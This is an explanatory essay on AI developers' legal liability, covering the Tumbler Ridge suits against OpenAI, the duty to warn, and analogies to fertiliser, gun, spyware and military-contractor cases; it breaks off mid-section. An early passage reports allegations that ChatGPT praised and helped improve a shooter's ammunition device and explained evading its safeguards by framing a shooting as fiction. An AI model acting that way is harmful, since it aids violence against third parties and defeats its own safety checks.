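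Families filed seven suits in federal court in San Francisco a few days later, claiming negligence and a defective product. Thirty more plaintiffs, including students, teachers and a principal who were at the school, sued in early September, bringing the total to 37 claims, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. British Columbia sued on 21 September. According to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*, the province also alleges that OpenAI's leaders rejected an internal recommendation to notify the police. kylaleelawyer's legal commentary *British Columbia Is Suing OpenAI. Winning Is the Hard Part* says the province's legal theory is new and faces real obstacles.

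OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the victims' suits, arguing that they belong in British Columbia. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, quotes OpenAI's claim that the province's interest in understanding the tragedy "far outweighs" California's interest in regulating local companies. Many witnesses and records are in the province. But the province filed its own suit in California three days later, which makes it awkward for OpenAI to invoke the province's interests. Money may also matter to both sides, because Canadian courts cap damages for pain and suffering and usually award much smaller punitive damages than American juries.

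The court appears not to have ruled on dismissal by 5 December 2026, but CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that on 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused OpenAI's request to seal all the chat logs. She ordered them to be released on 8 December, except for narrow redactions and the conversations about weapons and explosives. OpenAI had cited Canadian privacy law and the police investigation, but neither the police nor the province had asked for secrecy.

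The logs should help outsiders judge whether OpenAI's threshold was reasonable, but they may also shift attention to the product. Two articles in the magazine *Mother Jones*, summarised by CP24, reported that ChatGPT praised an ammunition device Van Rootselaar had printed, advised her on improving it, and explained how to get around its safeguards by presenting a shooting as fiction. The later article relied on unnamed sources. If the logs confirm this, OpenAI's product helped a dangerous user whom the company did not report, and OpenAI will have trouble arguing that she alone misused it.

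### The Florida State University suit

In the Florida State University suit, OpenAI denies that it could have known the gunman's plans or that it had a duty to warn, Law360 reported. It cannot easily deny knowledge in the Tumbler Ridge cases, because its employees had read the user's conversations and discussed calling the police.

If OpenAI is right about the facts in Florida, it has a better defence in the case where its monitoring found nothing. Someone advising a developer purely on legal risk would notice this.

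The Florida plaintiffs can still argue that OpenAI should have known. A widow alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack, according to Law360. Unlike a telephone company, which can say that it never listened to a call, OpenAI ran a product that had to process the gunman's messages to answer them. Courts usually ask what a company's employees knew or should have known, so processing alone may not count as knowledge, but it does make it harder to argue that detection was impossible.

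### Tarasoff and the therapist's duty

The best-known American decision on warning strangers arose from a killing in 1969. Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he was going to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but the psychologist could easily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain Poddar. They questioned and released him because he seemed rational, and the psychologist's superior told staff to take no further steps to confine him. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her that October.

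The parents of a woman whose killer had been in therapy brought *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). People generally have no legal duty to protect strangers, but the California Supreme Court applied an exception for defendants who have a special relationship with the dangerous person or the victim, and held that a therapist has one with a patient. A therapist who determines that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone, or who should have determined it by the standards of the profession, must take reasonable care to protect that person. Depending on the circumstances, this can mean warning the victim or calling the police.

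OpenAI resembles the therapist in some respects. People tell ChatGPT things they tell nobody else, and mental-health experts help the company assess difficult cases. Before breaking a user's privacy, the company asks whether there is an "imminent and credible risk" to others, a question familiar to psychiatrists. The allegation that its leaders overruled worried staff is also uncomfortably close to what happened at Berkeley, although the psychologist there did call the police.

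But a therapist agrees to treat a particular person, meets him and is trained to judge how dangerous he is. OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users, and its employees will know nothing about most of them. An employee who reviews a conversation sees text from a stranger who may be writing a thriller. A therapist can also try to have a patient committed to hospital, whereas a developer can do little except refuse to answer, or close or report the account.

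The comparison to a therapist's patient is weak for an ordinary user but much stronger for one whose conversations trained staff have read and assessed. A court that extended *Tarasoff* to developers would probably limit the duty to roughly those cases where a person had reviewed the conversations, and developers could then avoid the duty by not reviewing them.

Even therapists have only a limited duty to warn. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a county released a young offender who had threatened to kill an unspecified child in the neighbourhood, and he then killed one. The California Supreme Court found no duty to warn because there was no identifiable victim. A California statute now limits therapists' liability for failing to protect others to cases where the patient made a serious threat against reasonably identifiable victims. Whether the pupils of one small school would qualify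 depends on what Van Rootselaar wrote. Her victims' lawyers can also point out that telling the police about one user is much easier than warning a whole neighbourhood.

The Florida plaintiffs have less legal support. In *Boynton v. Burglass* (1991), a Florida appeals court refused to adopt *Tarasoff* even for psychiatrists, though the legislature has since required mental-health professionals to report some specific threats to the police.

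### Do these suits discourage monitoring?

A developer that reviews conversations will sometimes read about a user's plan to harm someone, misjudge it and be sued. A developer that keeps few records and employs no reviewers can say it did not know about the plan. Some developers might therefore cut back on human review or keep less data, and describe the change as a gain for privacy, which it would partly be. In *Cox v. Sony*, the related question was what internet providers must do about subscribers they know are pirating music.

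Developers could also respond by reporting far too many people. Hand's formula gives a rough idea of where the threshold should be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack does $100 million of harm and that a report to the police prevents half of the attacks it concerns. Each report costs $20,000, including staff time, police time and the distress of people reported by mistake. A report is then justified if the probability p that this user will attack satisfies

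p × 0.5 × $100 million > $20,000

which means p must exceed 1 in 2,500. On these numbers a developer should make reports that are nearly always mistaken, and a threshold of credible and imminent planning looks much too strict. But the other numbers would not stay the same. Police who received thousands of useless reports would prevent fewer than half the attacks, and people with violent thoughts would stop mentioning them to a chatbot that might have calmed them down.

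Justice William Clark made a similar objection in his *Tarasoff* dissent, predicting that patients would stop confiding in therapists and that violence would increase. *Doing Their Duty* (2014), by the economist Griffin Edwards, offers some evidence for this. It compared US states that adopted duty-to-warn laws at different times and found that a mandatory duty increased homicides by about 5%. This is one study of therapists, and states that adopted the duty may have differed in other ways, but it is a reason not to assume that more warnings mean fewer deaths. Eric Goldman, the law professor who criticised the Yolo ruling, told NPR that strict regulation could make chatbots less useful to the people who need them. He regards these suits as an attempt to regulate speech.

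Ignorance is a less reliable defence than the argument suggests, though. Negligence also covers what a company should have known, and *Tarasoff* holds therapists to a similar standard. If competitors run inexpensive classifiers for planned violence, a developer that deliberately does without them will struggle to justify its ignorance. It also gives up its best evidence of reasonable care, and it can still face the claim that the model's answers made the product defective. However, a plaintiff who argues that a developer should have known must first show that it had a duty to look, and courts have been reluctant to impose that duty on online services.

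The banned user's second account supports a different reply. OpenAI enforced its ban, but the user came back and the company did not notice. Liability for that failure would penalise weak enforcement, and developers could avoid it by enforcing better. The claim over the decision not to call the police depends instead on what the reviewers learned. A court could treat the two claims separately, allowing liability for a ban that was easy to evade while giving reviewers some latitude in close decisions about calling the police.

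Legislation could also separate the duty to report from the threat of a negligence verdict. Tim Marple, who used to work on detecting threats at OpenAI, told NPR that he favours mandatory reporting laws. US law already requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material they know about. It gives them substantial protection from liability for reporting, but does not require them to search for the material. A similar law for planned violence would establish what reviewers must do with what they find, though developers could still choose not to look. It would also be harder to write, because software cannot identify an intention to kill by matching it to a known example, as it can with abuse images.

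### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI has so far responded by promising more monitoring. O'Leary wrote that the company had made its referral criteria more flexible because a user may be dangerous without mentioning the target, means and timing of an attack. She added that under the new criteria, OpenAI would have reported the account it banned in June 2025. She also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic checks of the thresholds that trigger automated flags.

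The letter dates the work on the new criteria to "several months ago", and Global News could not get OpenAI to say exactly when they took effect. The date could matter in court because federal evidence rules generally stop plaintiffs from using improvements made after an injury to prove negligence, but not those made before it. If the new criteria were in force before 10 February, the plaintiffs could also ask why nobody applied them to accounts that OpenAI had already banned for violence.

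In a post of 30 October 2026, OpenAI said it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter. Rijo pointed out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) that the post gave no baseline, so readers cannot tell whether this was an increase. OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users, so the rate is roughly one referral per million users or fewer. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) lists other measures in the post, including less detailed answers about past mass attacks for users of any age and more cautious answers when a user's recent chats contain warning signs. OpenAI was also working on stricter limits on potentially dangerous information for users it believes are under 18.

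These changes count against the prediction that lawsuits make developers ignore violations, but OpenAI is an unusual case. Canadian ministers had summoned its representatives, and according to DW, officials warned of regulation if it did not change. A small developer that nobody is watching might choose differently. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI also plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027. The report would be much more informative if it gave the number of accounts flagged for violence, the share that reviewers referred to police, and the number of banned users OpenAI caught returning.

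## How courts have treated makers of fertiliser, guns and spyware

OpenAI could review the Tumbler Ridge attacker's conversations because it runs ChatGPT itself, but manufacturers of physical goods usually can't see how their products are used after sale. Fertiliser and guns are dual-use products, which have ordinary lawful uses but can also do serious harm. Victims of bombings and shootings have asked US courts to make manufacturers more careful about who gets these products, and have mostly lost. Spyware also has lawful uses, such as tracking terrorists. A court ruled against one spyware company, though for its own hacking rather than its customers' abuses.

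### The fertiliser in two bombs

On 26 February 1993, terrorists set off a bomb in the garage under the World Trade Center in New York, killing six people. On 19 April 1995, Timothy McVeigh blew up the Murrah federal building in Oklahoma City, killing 168. Both attacks led to lawsuits against companies whose fertiliser had allegedly been used in the bombs.

The Oklahoma City survivors sued ICI Explosives for negligence within weeks, accusing it of leaving out an additive that would have made its ammonium nitrate less explosive, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Blast Survivors Sue Chemical Manufacturer*. The Port Authority of New York and New Jersey, which owned the World Trade Center, made a similar claim against three manufacturers. Roth (1999) set out its allegations in *PA of New York and New Jersey v. Arcadian Corp. et al*, an opinion for the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit.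 In 1968 Samuel Porter had patented a way to stop the fertiliser from detonating by mixing in 5 to 10% of another fertiliser, at little extra cost. Anyone could use the process for free from 1985. Several states had considered requiring such an additive after anti-war protesters bombed a University of Wisconsin building, but the Port Authority said that manufacturers resisted and the bills failed. Britain and Ireland had already limited the nitrate content of fertiliser.

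The additive would have been a technical safeguard, and a cheap one under Hand's formula if it worked. That was doubtful, since the National Research Council, which advises the US government, concluded in 1998 that nobody had yet shown a practical way to make ammonium nitrate fertiliser unusable in bombs. The courts dismissed both suits before trial without deciding the question, assuming that the additive worked as the plaintiffs said.

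Roth gave two reasons why the manufacturers owed the Port Authority no duty of care. First, the maker of a raw material that is not dangerous in itself does not have to stop buyers from turning it into something dangerous, and this fertiliser could not explode until the terrorists mixed it with other chemicals. Second, a manufacturer has no duty to prevent a crime that is entirely foreign to the product's purpose. She added that the companies had no control over the fertiliser after selling it.

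The Port Authority argued that New Jersey law makes manufacturers responsible for foreseeable misuse. Roth replied that the test is what the industry could reasonably have anticipated. She considered this bombing only a "remote or theoretical possibility", given that the past incidents were an accidental explosion 50 years earlier, a single American bombing almost 30 years earlier and scattered attacks abroad. This is the least convincing part of her opinion, because the Port Authority had also alleged that Peru banned sales of these fertilisers in 1992 after guerrillas used them extensively in bombs.

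New York law gave the manufacturers a defence even if the misuse was foreseeable. Roth cited a case in which a customer died after somebody put cyanide in Tylenol capsules. The same thing had happened four years earlier, yet the court held that the manufacturer had no duty to design its product to frustrate criminal tampering. She concluded that New York law does not require a manufacturer to prevent a later alteration that creates the danger, however predictable that alteration is.

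The Oklahoma City suit failed on causation. In *Gaines-Tabb v. Ici Explosives USA, Inc*, the trial judge, Russell (1996), applied Oklahoma's test for a supervening (or superseding) cause, which must be independent of the original act, sufficient by itself to cause the injury, and not reasonably foreseeable. Russell accepted that ICI could have foreseen that a terrorist might try to use ammonium nitrate in a bomb somewhere in the country, but he thought this was too general. The ordinary buyer was a farmer, and one of the bombers had allegedly bought the material under a false name at a farm cooperative in Kansas.

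The survivors also hurt their case by alleging that ICI had sold explosive-grade material mislabelled as fertiliser, and that real fertiliser could not have made such a bomb. Russell replied that labelling the material as a product nearly useless to bombers would hardly encourage them to buy it. The federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit upheld his ruling in November 1998. Roth found that court's reasoning persuasive and held that the terrorists' crime had broken the chain of causation in her case too.

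The Port Authority had also argued that the manufacturers should have told dealers to check that buyers had a lawful purpose, the nearest thing to a use restriction. Both appeals courts held that manufacturers had no duty to warn dealers about criminal misuse, and Roth doubted that a warning would have stopped such determined terrorists. The law therefore did not require these companies to write or enforce a rule about who could buy fertiliser.

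Judge William Hoeveler agreed with the result in the World Trade Center case, but he warned that both rulings rested largely on "a slender and temporal reed", the idea that the crime was unforeseeable. He thought that experience and a failure to use available safeguards might in time create new duties for manufacturers. After two such bombings, a court would struggle to call a third unforeseeable, though in New York that might not change the outcome.

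Regulation has since changed how companies sell fertiliser more than these lawsuits did. EU law generally bars the public from buying fertiliser high in ammonium nitrate, though farmers still can. In the US, the industry and federal officials asked dealers to watch for suspicious buyers after the Oklahoma City bombing, but dealers did not have to comply. Congress passed a law in 2007 to make buyers and sellers register with the Department of Homeland Security. The department proposed detailed rules in 2011 but had not finalised them more than a decade later.

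### Guns and the 2005 immunity statute

Gun makers faced heavier legal pressure, and one agreed to change its rules for dealers. The Congressional Research Service's *The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act* (2025) describes a wave of suits by cities and shooting victims. In 1998, for example, Chicago sued 22 manufacturers, 12 gun shops and four distributors over what gun crime cost its police, fire department and hospitals.

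In March 2000 Smith & Wesson tried to escape such suits through an agreement with the Clinton administration and several cities. It promised to supply only dealers who followed a code of conduct that required background checks for all sales at gun shows and a delay for customers buying several handguns at once. Gun owners boycotted the company over the agreement, and its British owner sold it the next year at a heavy loss. The other big manufacturers did not sign, and they gained from refusing. Smith & Wesson never put most of the code into practice.

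Congress removed most of the legal pressure on the gun industry in 2005 with the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, which bars most civil suits against gun manufacturers and sellers over crimes that other people commit with their guns. Victims can still sue if, for instance, a defective gun goes off by accident or a shop hands a gun to someone it knows is likely to misuse it. Plaintiffs have fought hardest over the "predicate exception", which applies when a manufacturer or seller knowingly breaks a law "applicable to the sale or marketing" of guns and the violation is a proximate (sufficiently direct) cause of the harm. Earlier versions of the bill also allowed suits for gross negligence, but Congress left that out, so a manufacturer that is merely careless about its dealers is usually protected.

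The Congressional Research Service mentions a study that found the statute increased the production and sale of handguns but had little effect on rifles and other long guns. This is some evidence that the threat of lawsuits had held back supply.

Courts disagree about which laws count for the exception. Two federal appeals courts decided that general public nuisance laws do not, but the Connecticut Supreme Court took a broader view in *Soto v. Bushmaster* (2019). The case arose from the 2012 massacre at Sandy Hook Elementary School, where a gunman killed 20 children and six adults with a Bushmaster rifle. Victims' families alleged that the companies had advertised the rifle for "waging war and killing human beings", in breach of the state's law against unfair trade practices. As a child, the gunman had dreamed of joining the army, and the families argued that this made him especially susceptible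 to military-style advertising.

The court let this claim proceed, reasoning that governments have traditionally used consumer-protection law to police the marketing of dangerous products. But it rejected the claim that selling such a rifle to civilians was itself negligent. In 2022 the families settled for $73 million, paid by the insurers of Remington, Bushmaster's parent company, which had twice gone bankrupt. No jury decided whether the advertisements had influenced the gunman, and the link was open to dispute because his mother had bought the rifle.

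*Soto* also showed state legislatures a way around the federal immunity. California and New Jersey later passed laws that impose specific duties on the gun industry, so that violating those duties can trigger the predicate exception. California's law requires companies to establish, implement and enforce reasonable controls over sales and distribution. A manufacturer that had a dealer code but ignored it would violate that law.

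### What counts as aiding and abetting

Mexico tried to use the same exception in 2021, when it sued seven American manufacturers, alleging that they had aided and abetted dealers who illegally sold guns to traffickers supplying the drug cartels. Mexico said the companies knew which dealers were responsible but kept supplying them. It also said the companies could have monitored dealers and banned bulk sales or sales from dealers' homes. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the suit in June 2025.

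Aiding and abetting means helping someone else commit a wrong. In *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos*, Kagan (2025) wrote for the court that the helper must take an active step and intend the crime to succeed. She relied on a test by Learned Hand, the judge in the barge case, which requires the helper to take part in the crime "as in something that he wishes to bring about". A merchant does not become an accomplice merely by knowing that some customers will misuse the goods.

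Kagan contrasted two earlier cases. In *Direct Sales v. United States* (1943), a mail-order pharmacy sold a small-town doctor 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain morphine tablets a month, at least 300 times as much morphine by weight as a typical doctor needed. The pharmacy gave him discounts and pressed him to buy more, although federal officials had warned it that lawbreaking doctors were using it as a supplier. The Supreme Court upheld the pharmacy's conviction. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), victims of a terrorist attack accused social-media companies of knowing that Islamic State supporters used their platforms and failing to remove those users. The companies won because they had treated those users like everyone else and had at most "stood back and watched".

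Kagan thought the gun makers' conduct was closer to Twitter's. The manufacturers sold to independent wholesalers, not directly to dealers, and by Mexico's own account they treated rogue dealers no better than honest ones. Mexico had not named the rogue dealers or explained how the manufacturers would have identified them. Kagan accepted that responsible manufacturers might well restrict how their dealers sell guns, but she called the failure to do so "passive nonfeasance", which rarely amounts to aiding and abetting.

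She also gave little weight to pistols with names such as "El Jefe", because millions of law-abiding Hispanic Americans might like them too. Just Security's *SCOTUS Rules for Gun Manufacturers in Mexico Suit But Denies Blanket Immunity* emphasises that gun makers can still be liable. A plaintiff would have a much better case if they could name a crooked dealer and show that a manufacturer had courted the dealer's business, as the pharmacy courted the doctor's.

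### NSO and the hacking of WhatsApp

NSO Group, an Israeli company, makes Pegasus, a program that can secretly read a phone's messages and turn on its microphone. NSO says that it sells only to government agencies it has vetted and that its contracts limit the use of Pegasus to fighting terrorism and serious crime. But researchers and journalists have found Pegasus on the phones of reporters, activists and politicians. The restriction was at least partly genuine, since court filings made public in 2024 showed that NSO had cut off ten customers for abuse.

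In 2019 WhatsApp discovered that NSO's Pegasus spyware had targeted about 1,400 of its users through WhatsApp's network, and it sued NSO in California. NSO argued that it shared its government customers' immunity from suit, but the Ninth Circuit disagreed. NSO also said that its customers chose the targets and operated the program. WhatsApp's lawyers responded with testimony from NSO staff that a customer only entered a phone number and NSO's system did the rest.

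In December 2024 Judge Phyllis Hamilton ruled that NSO had violated federal and California laws against computer hacking and had breached WhatsApp's terms of service. WhatsApp therefore won a claim based on a written use restriction, though against a company that was easy to identify and had accepted the terms when it opened accounts.

The jury had only to set the damages. In May 2025 it awarded WhatsApp $444,719 for the cost of dealing with the attack, and about $167 million in punitive damages. Kovacs (2025), in *NSO Ordered to Stop Hacking WhatsApp, but Damages Cut to $4 Million*, reported that Hamilton found the punitive award excessive that October. She limited it to nine times the compensatory damages:

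9 × $444,719 = $4,002,471

Hamilton also permanently barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp's users. That order was probably a greater threat to NSO than the reduced damages, since the company had argued that the ban could put it out of business.

WhatsApp soon had trouble enforcing the injunction. According to The Straits Times' *Meta takes legal action against Israeli spyware firm NSO* (2026), Meta said in June 2026 that it had disrupted new NSO-linked attempts to trick users into clicking malicious links, and it asked Hamilton to hold NSO in contempt of court. Smalley's *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt* (2026) reports that she refused in October. Hamilton required "clear and convincing evidence", but WhatsApp had relied entirely on testimony from one Meta security engineer. She wrote that WhatsApp had taken "a calculated risk" by limiting the detail it provided.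 WhatsApp may have wanted to avoid teaching attackers how it detects them, but withholding detail made the violation harder to prove. The injunction appears to have still been in force in early December 2026.

NSO lost because it had broken into WhatsApp's systems, not because it had failed to control its customers. It would still have broken into them if every target had been a terrorist and every customer had followed its rules. The people whose phones Pegasus infected were not plaintiffs, so the judgment did not decide whether NSO must compensate them for a customer's abuse.

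### Comparing these products with AI models

The table compares the three products with an AI model that runs on the developer's own servers and with one whose weights anyone can download.

| | Control after the sale | Knowledge of particular users | Marketing | Immunity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fertiliser | None | None alleged in either case | Aimed at farmers | None |
| Guns | None over the gun, some over which wholesalers to supply | Mexico could not show that makers had identified rogue dealers | Central to *Soto* | Broad, with exceptions |
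| Spyware | NSO's system carried out the attacks | NSO knew which governments were its customers | Sold for surveillance | Claimed, but the court rejected it |
| Hosted model | The developer can block requests and close accounts | Possible if the developer monitors use | Varies | Section 230 protection is doubtful |
| Downloadable weights | Almost none | Usually none | Varies | Section 230 protection is doubtful |

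A maker's control over its product explains more of these results than anything else. ICI could do nothing about its fertiliser once a bomber had it, whereas a developer that hosts its model can introduce a new filter for every user at once. Such a developer cannot use Roth's argument that the manufacturers had lost control of their product. But its position still differs from NSO's, because NSO built Pegasus to break into phones and no chatbot developer wants its model to help with a bombing.

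A developer that publishes weights can make better use of the fertiliser cases. If somebody trains away the model's refusals and then asks it for bomb instructions, the developer can argue that this alteration created the danger. In New York that argument might succeed even if the developer expected the alteration. The argument would not help a developer whose model gave bomb instructions without being altered. The fertiliser rulings therefore give even a developer that publishes weights a legal reason to train refusals into the model before releasing it.

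Neither kind of developer could easily persuade a court that bomb-making is only a remote possibility if its own policy forbids it.

**Knowledge** that some users are criminals does not by itself make a developer liable for aiding and abetting them under Kagan's ruling. Even knowing who they are may not be enough if the developer treats them like everyone else, a question that also arose for internet providers in *Cox v. Sony*. A chatbot that writes a plan for a particular attack provides active help, but a plaintiff would still have to show that the developer intended to help. The victims at Tumbler Ridge therefore have a better chance with negligence, where they need not prove intent and OpenAI's knowledge counts for more.

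Liability for marketing does not depend on control, so it could apply to downloadable weights as easily as to a hosted service. A developer that promoted an "uncensored" model as useful for stalking or making weapons would risk a claim like the one in *Soto*. Advertising a model as powerful or unrestricted would be much weaker evidence, for roughly the reason Kagan gave about the pistols.

AI developers have no statute like the one that gave gun makers immunity in 2005, so the small number of judgments against gun makers since then is poor evidence of how a negligence suit against an AI developer would end. But immunity only partly explains why there are so few judgments. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), New York's highest court had already held that gun makers had no duty to shooting victims to take reasonable care in marketing and distributing handguns. The court was reluctant to make a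 manufacturer responsible for criminals it could not control. It might treat the developer of a hosted model differently, because that developer has more control over its users than a gun maker does.

### A product that can refuse

A bag of ammonium nitrate works the same way for a farmer and a bomber, so the manufacturer can only change it for everyone or try to control who buys it. A hosted model receives requests in words, which often reveal the user's purpose, so it can explain to a farmer how to store fertiliser safely and decline to tell a bomber how to detonate it. Because the developer does not have to weaken the product for every customer, the burden of precaution (B in Hand's formula) can be much lower than it was for ICI.

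This advantage is smaller when a bomber poses as a farmer. The developer also has two arguments that a fertiliser company lacks. It can say that the bomber could have found the same information elsewhere, whereas nobody can build this kind of bomb without the physical material. It can also claim that the First Amendment protects a model's answers.

The raw-material argument is also weaker for AI. Roth stressed that the terrorists had to process the fertiliser before it became dangerous. A chatbot that writes out complete instructions, corrects the user's mistakes and suggests a better design has done some of that work itself. It is closer to an adviser than to a raw material, and a court would have to decide whether rules for component makers apply.

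Dealers and the police have a chance to notice someone buying enough fertiliser for a large bomb, but not someone downloading a model's weights. The developer therefore has to decide which safeguards to build in before it publishes the weights.

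## The government contractor defence

Congress protected gun makers, but judges created the government contractor defence. It shields companies that supply the federal government from some state tort suits over things the government itself specified or ordered. It matters most to soldiers, who usually can't sue the government and therefore sue its suppliers.

### Why injured soldiers sue the supplier

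Nobody can sue the US government unless Congress allows it. In 1946 Congress allowed most negligence suits by passing the Federal Tort Claims Act, which makes the government liable for its employees' carelessness roughly as a private employer would be. The statute's exceptions include one for the military's "combatant activities" in time of war, but none specifically for soldiers hurt in peacetime.

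The Supreme Court itself added that exception in *Feres v. United States* (1950), which decided three cases together. One soldier died in a fire at a New York barracks with a defective heating plant. Another died after allegedly careless treatment by army surgeons. The third survived an army operation, but about eight months later a surgeon found a towel marked "Medical Department U.S. Army" in his stomach.

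Justice Robert Jackson held that soldiers cannot sue the government over injuries from their service. He reasoned that no private employer resembles an army, that soldiers cannot choose which state's law governs their claims, and that Congress had already provided pensions and other benefits. One widow could expect more than $22,000 in benefits, whereas Illinois law capped damages for a death at $15,000. That comparison is much weaker today because juries can now award far more.

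Jackson admitted that the statute gave him little guidance and that Congress could correct him. Congress has made only a small change. In 2019 it let service members file claims with the military over malpractice by its doctors, but they still cannot take those claims to court. A soldier on leave whose car collides with a government vehicle can sue, because that accident has nothing to do with military duty.

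The *Feres* rule does not protect the company that made a soldier's equipment. *Boyle as Constitutional Preemption* (2025), a law review article, describes a typical case in which a dead Marine's estate could not sue the United States or the officials who had approved his helicopter's design, so his father sued the manufacturer.

### The hatch that opened outwards

The Marine was David Boyle, the copilot of a CH-53D helicopter that crashed off Virginia Beach during a training exercise on 27 April 1983. He survived the impact but drowned because he could not get out. His father argued that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outwards, so water pressure held it shut once the helicopter was under water, and because other equipment obstructed the handle. A jury ordered Sikorsky, the division of United Technologies that built the helicopter, to pay $725,000.

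Sikorsky replied that the military had approved the hatch. In *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that such approval could defeat a state tort claim, although Congress had never passed a law creating this defence.

Justice Antonin Scalia based the defence on another exception in the Federal Tort Claims Act, which stops people from suing the government over its officials' policy choices, even bad ones. Choosing a design for military equipment is such a choice, because officials must trade safety against effectiveness in combat. If juries could make the manufacturer pay for the government's choice, the manufacturer would either refuse to build the design or raise its price. With a higher price, taxpayers would pay for a decision that the exception was meant to protect.

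Scalia did not think every military contract created this conflict. Virginia law, as Boyle's father understood it, required one kind of hatch and the contract required another, so Sikorsky could not satisfy both. Scalia contrasted this with a government order for an air conditioner that specifies only its cooling capacity. If state law requires a safety feature, the manufacturer can add it and still fill the order. Nobody would suggest, he wrote, that the contract generally excuses the manufacturer from state law.

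He also refused to base the defence on *Feres*, as several lower courts had done. *Feres* would have protected manufacturers too broadly, since a soldier could not have sued even over a standard product the government had bought from stock. It would also have protected them too narrowly, because it does not apply to civilians. A family living near an airbase could have sued the maker of a fighter jet over engine noise, even though the military had chosen the engines.

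### The three conditions

Under *Boyle*, state law cannot make a supplier liable for a design defect in military equipment if:

1. the United States approved reasonably precise specifications;
2. the equipment conformed to them;
3. the supplier warned the United States about dangers that the supplier knew of and the government did not.

The first two conditions are meant to ensure that a government official, and not just the contractor, considered the feature in question. The contractor can draw up the design itself, as long as the government approves it.

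A product sold off the shelf usually fails the first condition. Scalia imagined an official who orders helicopters by model number, and the model happens to have hatches that open outwards. The official never chose that hatch design, so the courts have no federal decision to protect.

The third condition gives a supplier a reason to disclose the dangers it knows about. Scalia explained that without this condition, a supplier might lose the contract by reporting a danger but would escape liability by keeping quiet.

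Suppose, with invented numbers, that a supplier discovers a flaw before delivery. If it reports the flaw, there is a 30% chance that it loses a contract worth $20 million in profit, an expected cost of $6 million. If it hides the flaw, it loses the defence. With a 1 in 5 chance of an accident that leads to $50 million in damages, hiding the flaw has an expected cost of $10 million. In general, a supplier that cares only about money will report the flaw if

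q × V < p × L

where q is the chance of losing the contract, V its value, p the chance of a successful lawsuit and L the damages. If the chance of a lawsuit were only 1 in 10, hiding the flaw would cost $5 million and the supplier would keep quiet. The condition therefore works poorly for flaws that are unlikely to cause harm or hard to trace.

A bigger weakness of the disclosure requirement is that it covers only dangers the supplier actually knew about, while ordinary negligence law also covers dangers it should have known about. Justice William Brennan pointed out in dissent that Sikorsky would still have the defence even if it had missed faults in Boyle's hatch that any competent engineer would have noticed. A supplier that doesn't test its product has nothing to disclose, much as an AI developer that doesn't monitor its users has no dangerous conversations to report.

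Boyle's father had proposed a stricter rule. A supplier that had played more than a minimal part in the design could use the defence only if it had warned the government of the risks and disclosed any safer alternatives it reasonably knew of, and the government had approved the dangerous design anyway. Scalia thought this would discourage suppliers from helping with design, because they would be liable unless they identified every defect.

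Brennan also objected that the government's approval might be "no more than a rubber stamp" from an official who never noticed the defect. Lower courts have partly answered this objection. In *Trevino v. General Dynamics* (1989), a case about navy divers who died in a submarine's diving chamber, a federal appeals court held that officials must actually review a design for their signature to count as approval. Brennan's remaining objection was that Congress had refused to pass a statute creating such a defence, though contractors had campaigned for one for years.

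### Who paid for Agent Orange

During the Vietnam War, the military sprayed a herbicide called Agent Orange to destroy the enemy's hiding places and food supplies. It bought the herbicide from several chemical companies between 1964 and 1968 and used a wartime production law to compel them to make it. The military prescribed the formula and told the companies to mark each drum with a three-inch orange band and nothing else to identify the contents.

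In the late 1970s veterans began suing nine manufacturers, alleging that dioxin, a toxic by-product in the herbicide, had made them ill. One judge ruled in 1983 that the contractor defence protected some of the companies. The case then moved to another judge, who decided the question needed a trial. In May 1984, hours before the trial was due to start, the manufacturers settled for $180 million.

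Nearly 300 plaintiffs opted out of the settlement, and in 1987 a federal appeals court ruled that the contractor defence barred their claims. The companies had therefore paid $180 million to settle claims they would probably have defeated, though they could not have been sure of that in 1984, four years before *Boyle*.

Two of them, Hercules and the much smaller Wm. T. Thompson, asked the government for reimbursement. Hercules had contributed $18.8 million and Thompson $3.1 million, and together they had spent more than $9 million on their defence. The Supreme Court rejected their claims by six votes to two in *Hercules, Inc. v. United States* (1996).

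Chief Justice William Rehnquist found no promise of reimbursement in the contracts and declined to infer one. When the government supplies detailed specifications, it implicitly promises that a contractor who follows them will be able to do the job, but not that it will pay if somebody later sues. Federal law also generally forbids officials to commit money that Congress has not appropriated, so an official was unlikely to have agreed to cover lawsuits of unlimited size. Thompson pointed out that the wartime production law protects people from liability for obeying an order under it. Rehnquist answered that this might give Thompson a defence against a lawsuit, but did not oblige the government to reimburse Thompson.

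Justice Stephen Breyer thought the companies deserved a chance to prove their case. They alleged that the government had known more than they did about the dangers and kept quiet, had stopped them from printing safety instructions on the drums, and had let soldiers use the empty drums for showers and barbecues. A company that does not know about a risk cannot charge extra for taking it, and these companies said the government had not let them refuse the work.

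The companies' appeal to fairness is strong if those allegations are true. Rehnquist replied that the veterans could not recover from the government either. The defence protects a supplier from having to pay a judgment, but not from the cost of fighting or settling a lawsuit. Later contractors that want the government to cover that cost need an explicit promise.

The drums also show that the third condition benefits the government. The supplier has to warn the government, but nothing in *Boyle* requires that warning to reach the soldier.

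### The 3M earplugs

The Combat Arms earplug, made by Aearo and later by its parent company 3M, had two ends. One was meant to block steady noise, and the other to soften gunfire while letting the soldier hear speech. Hundreds of thousands of service members and veterans brought claims that the plug had failed to protect their hearing.

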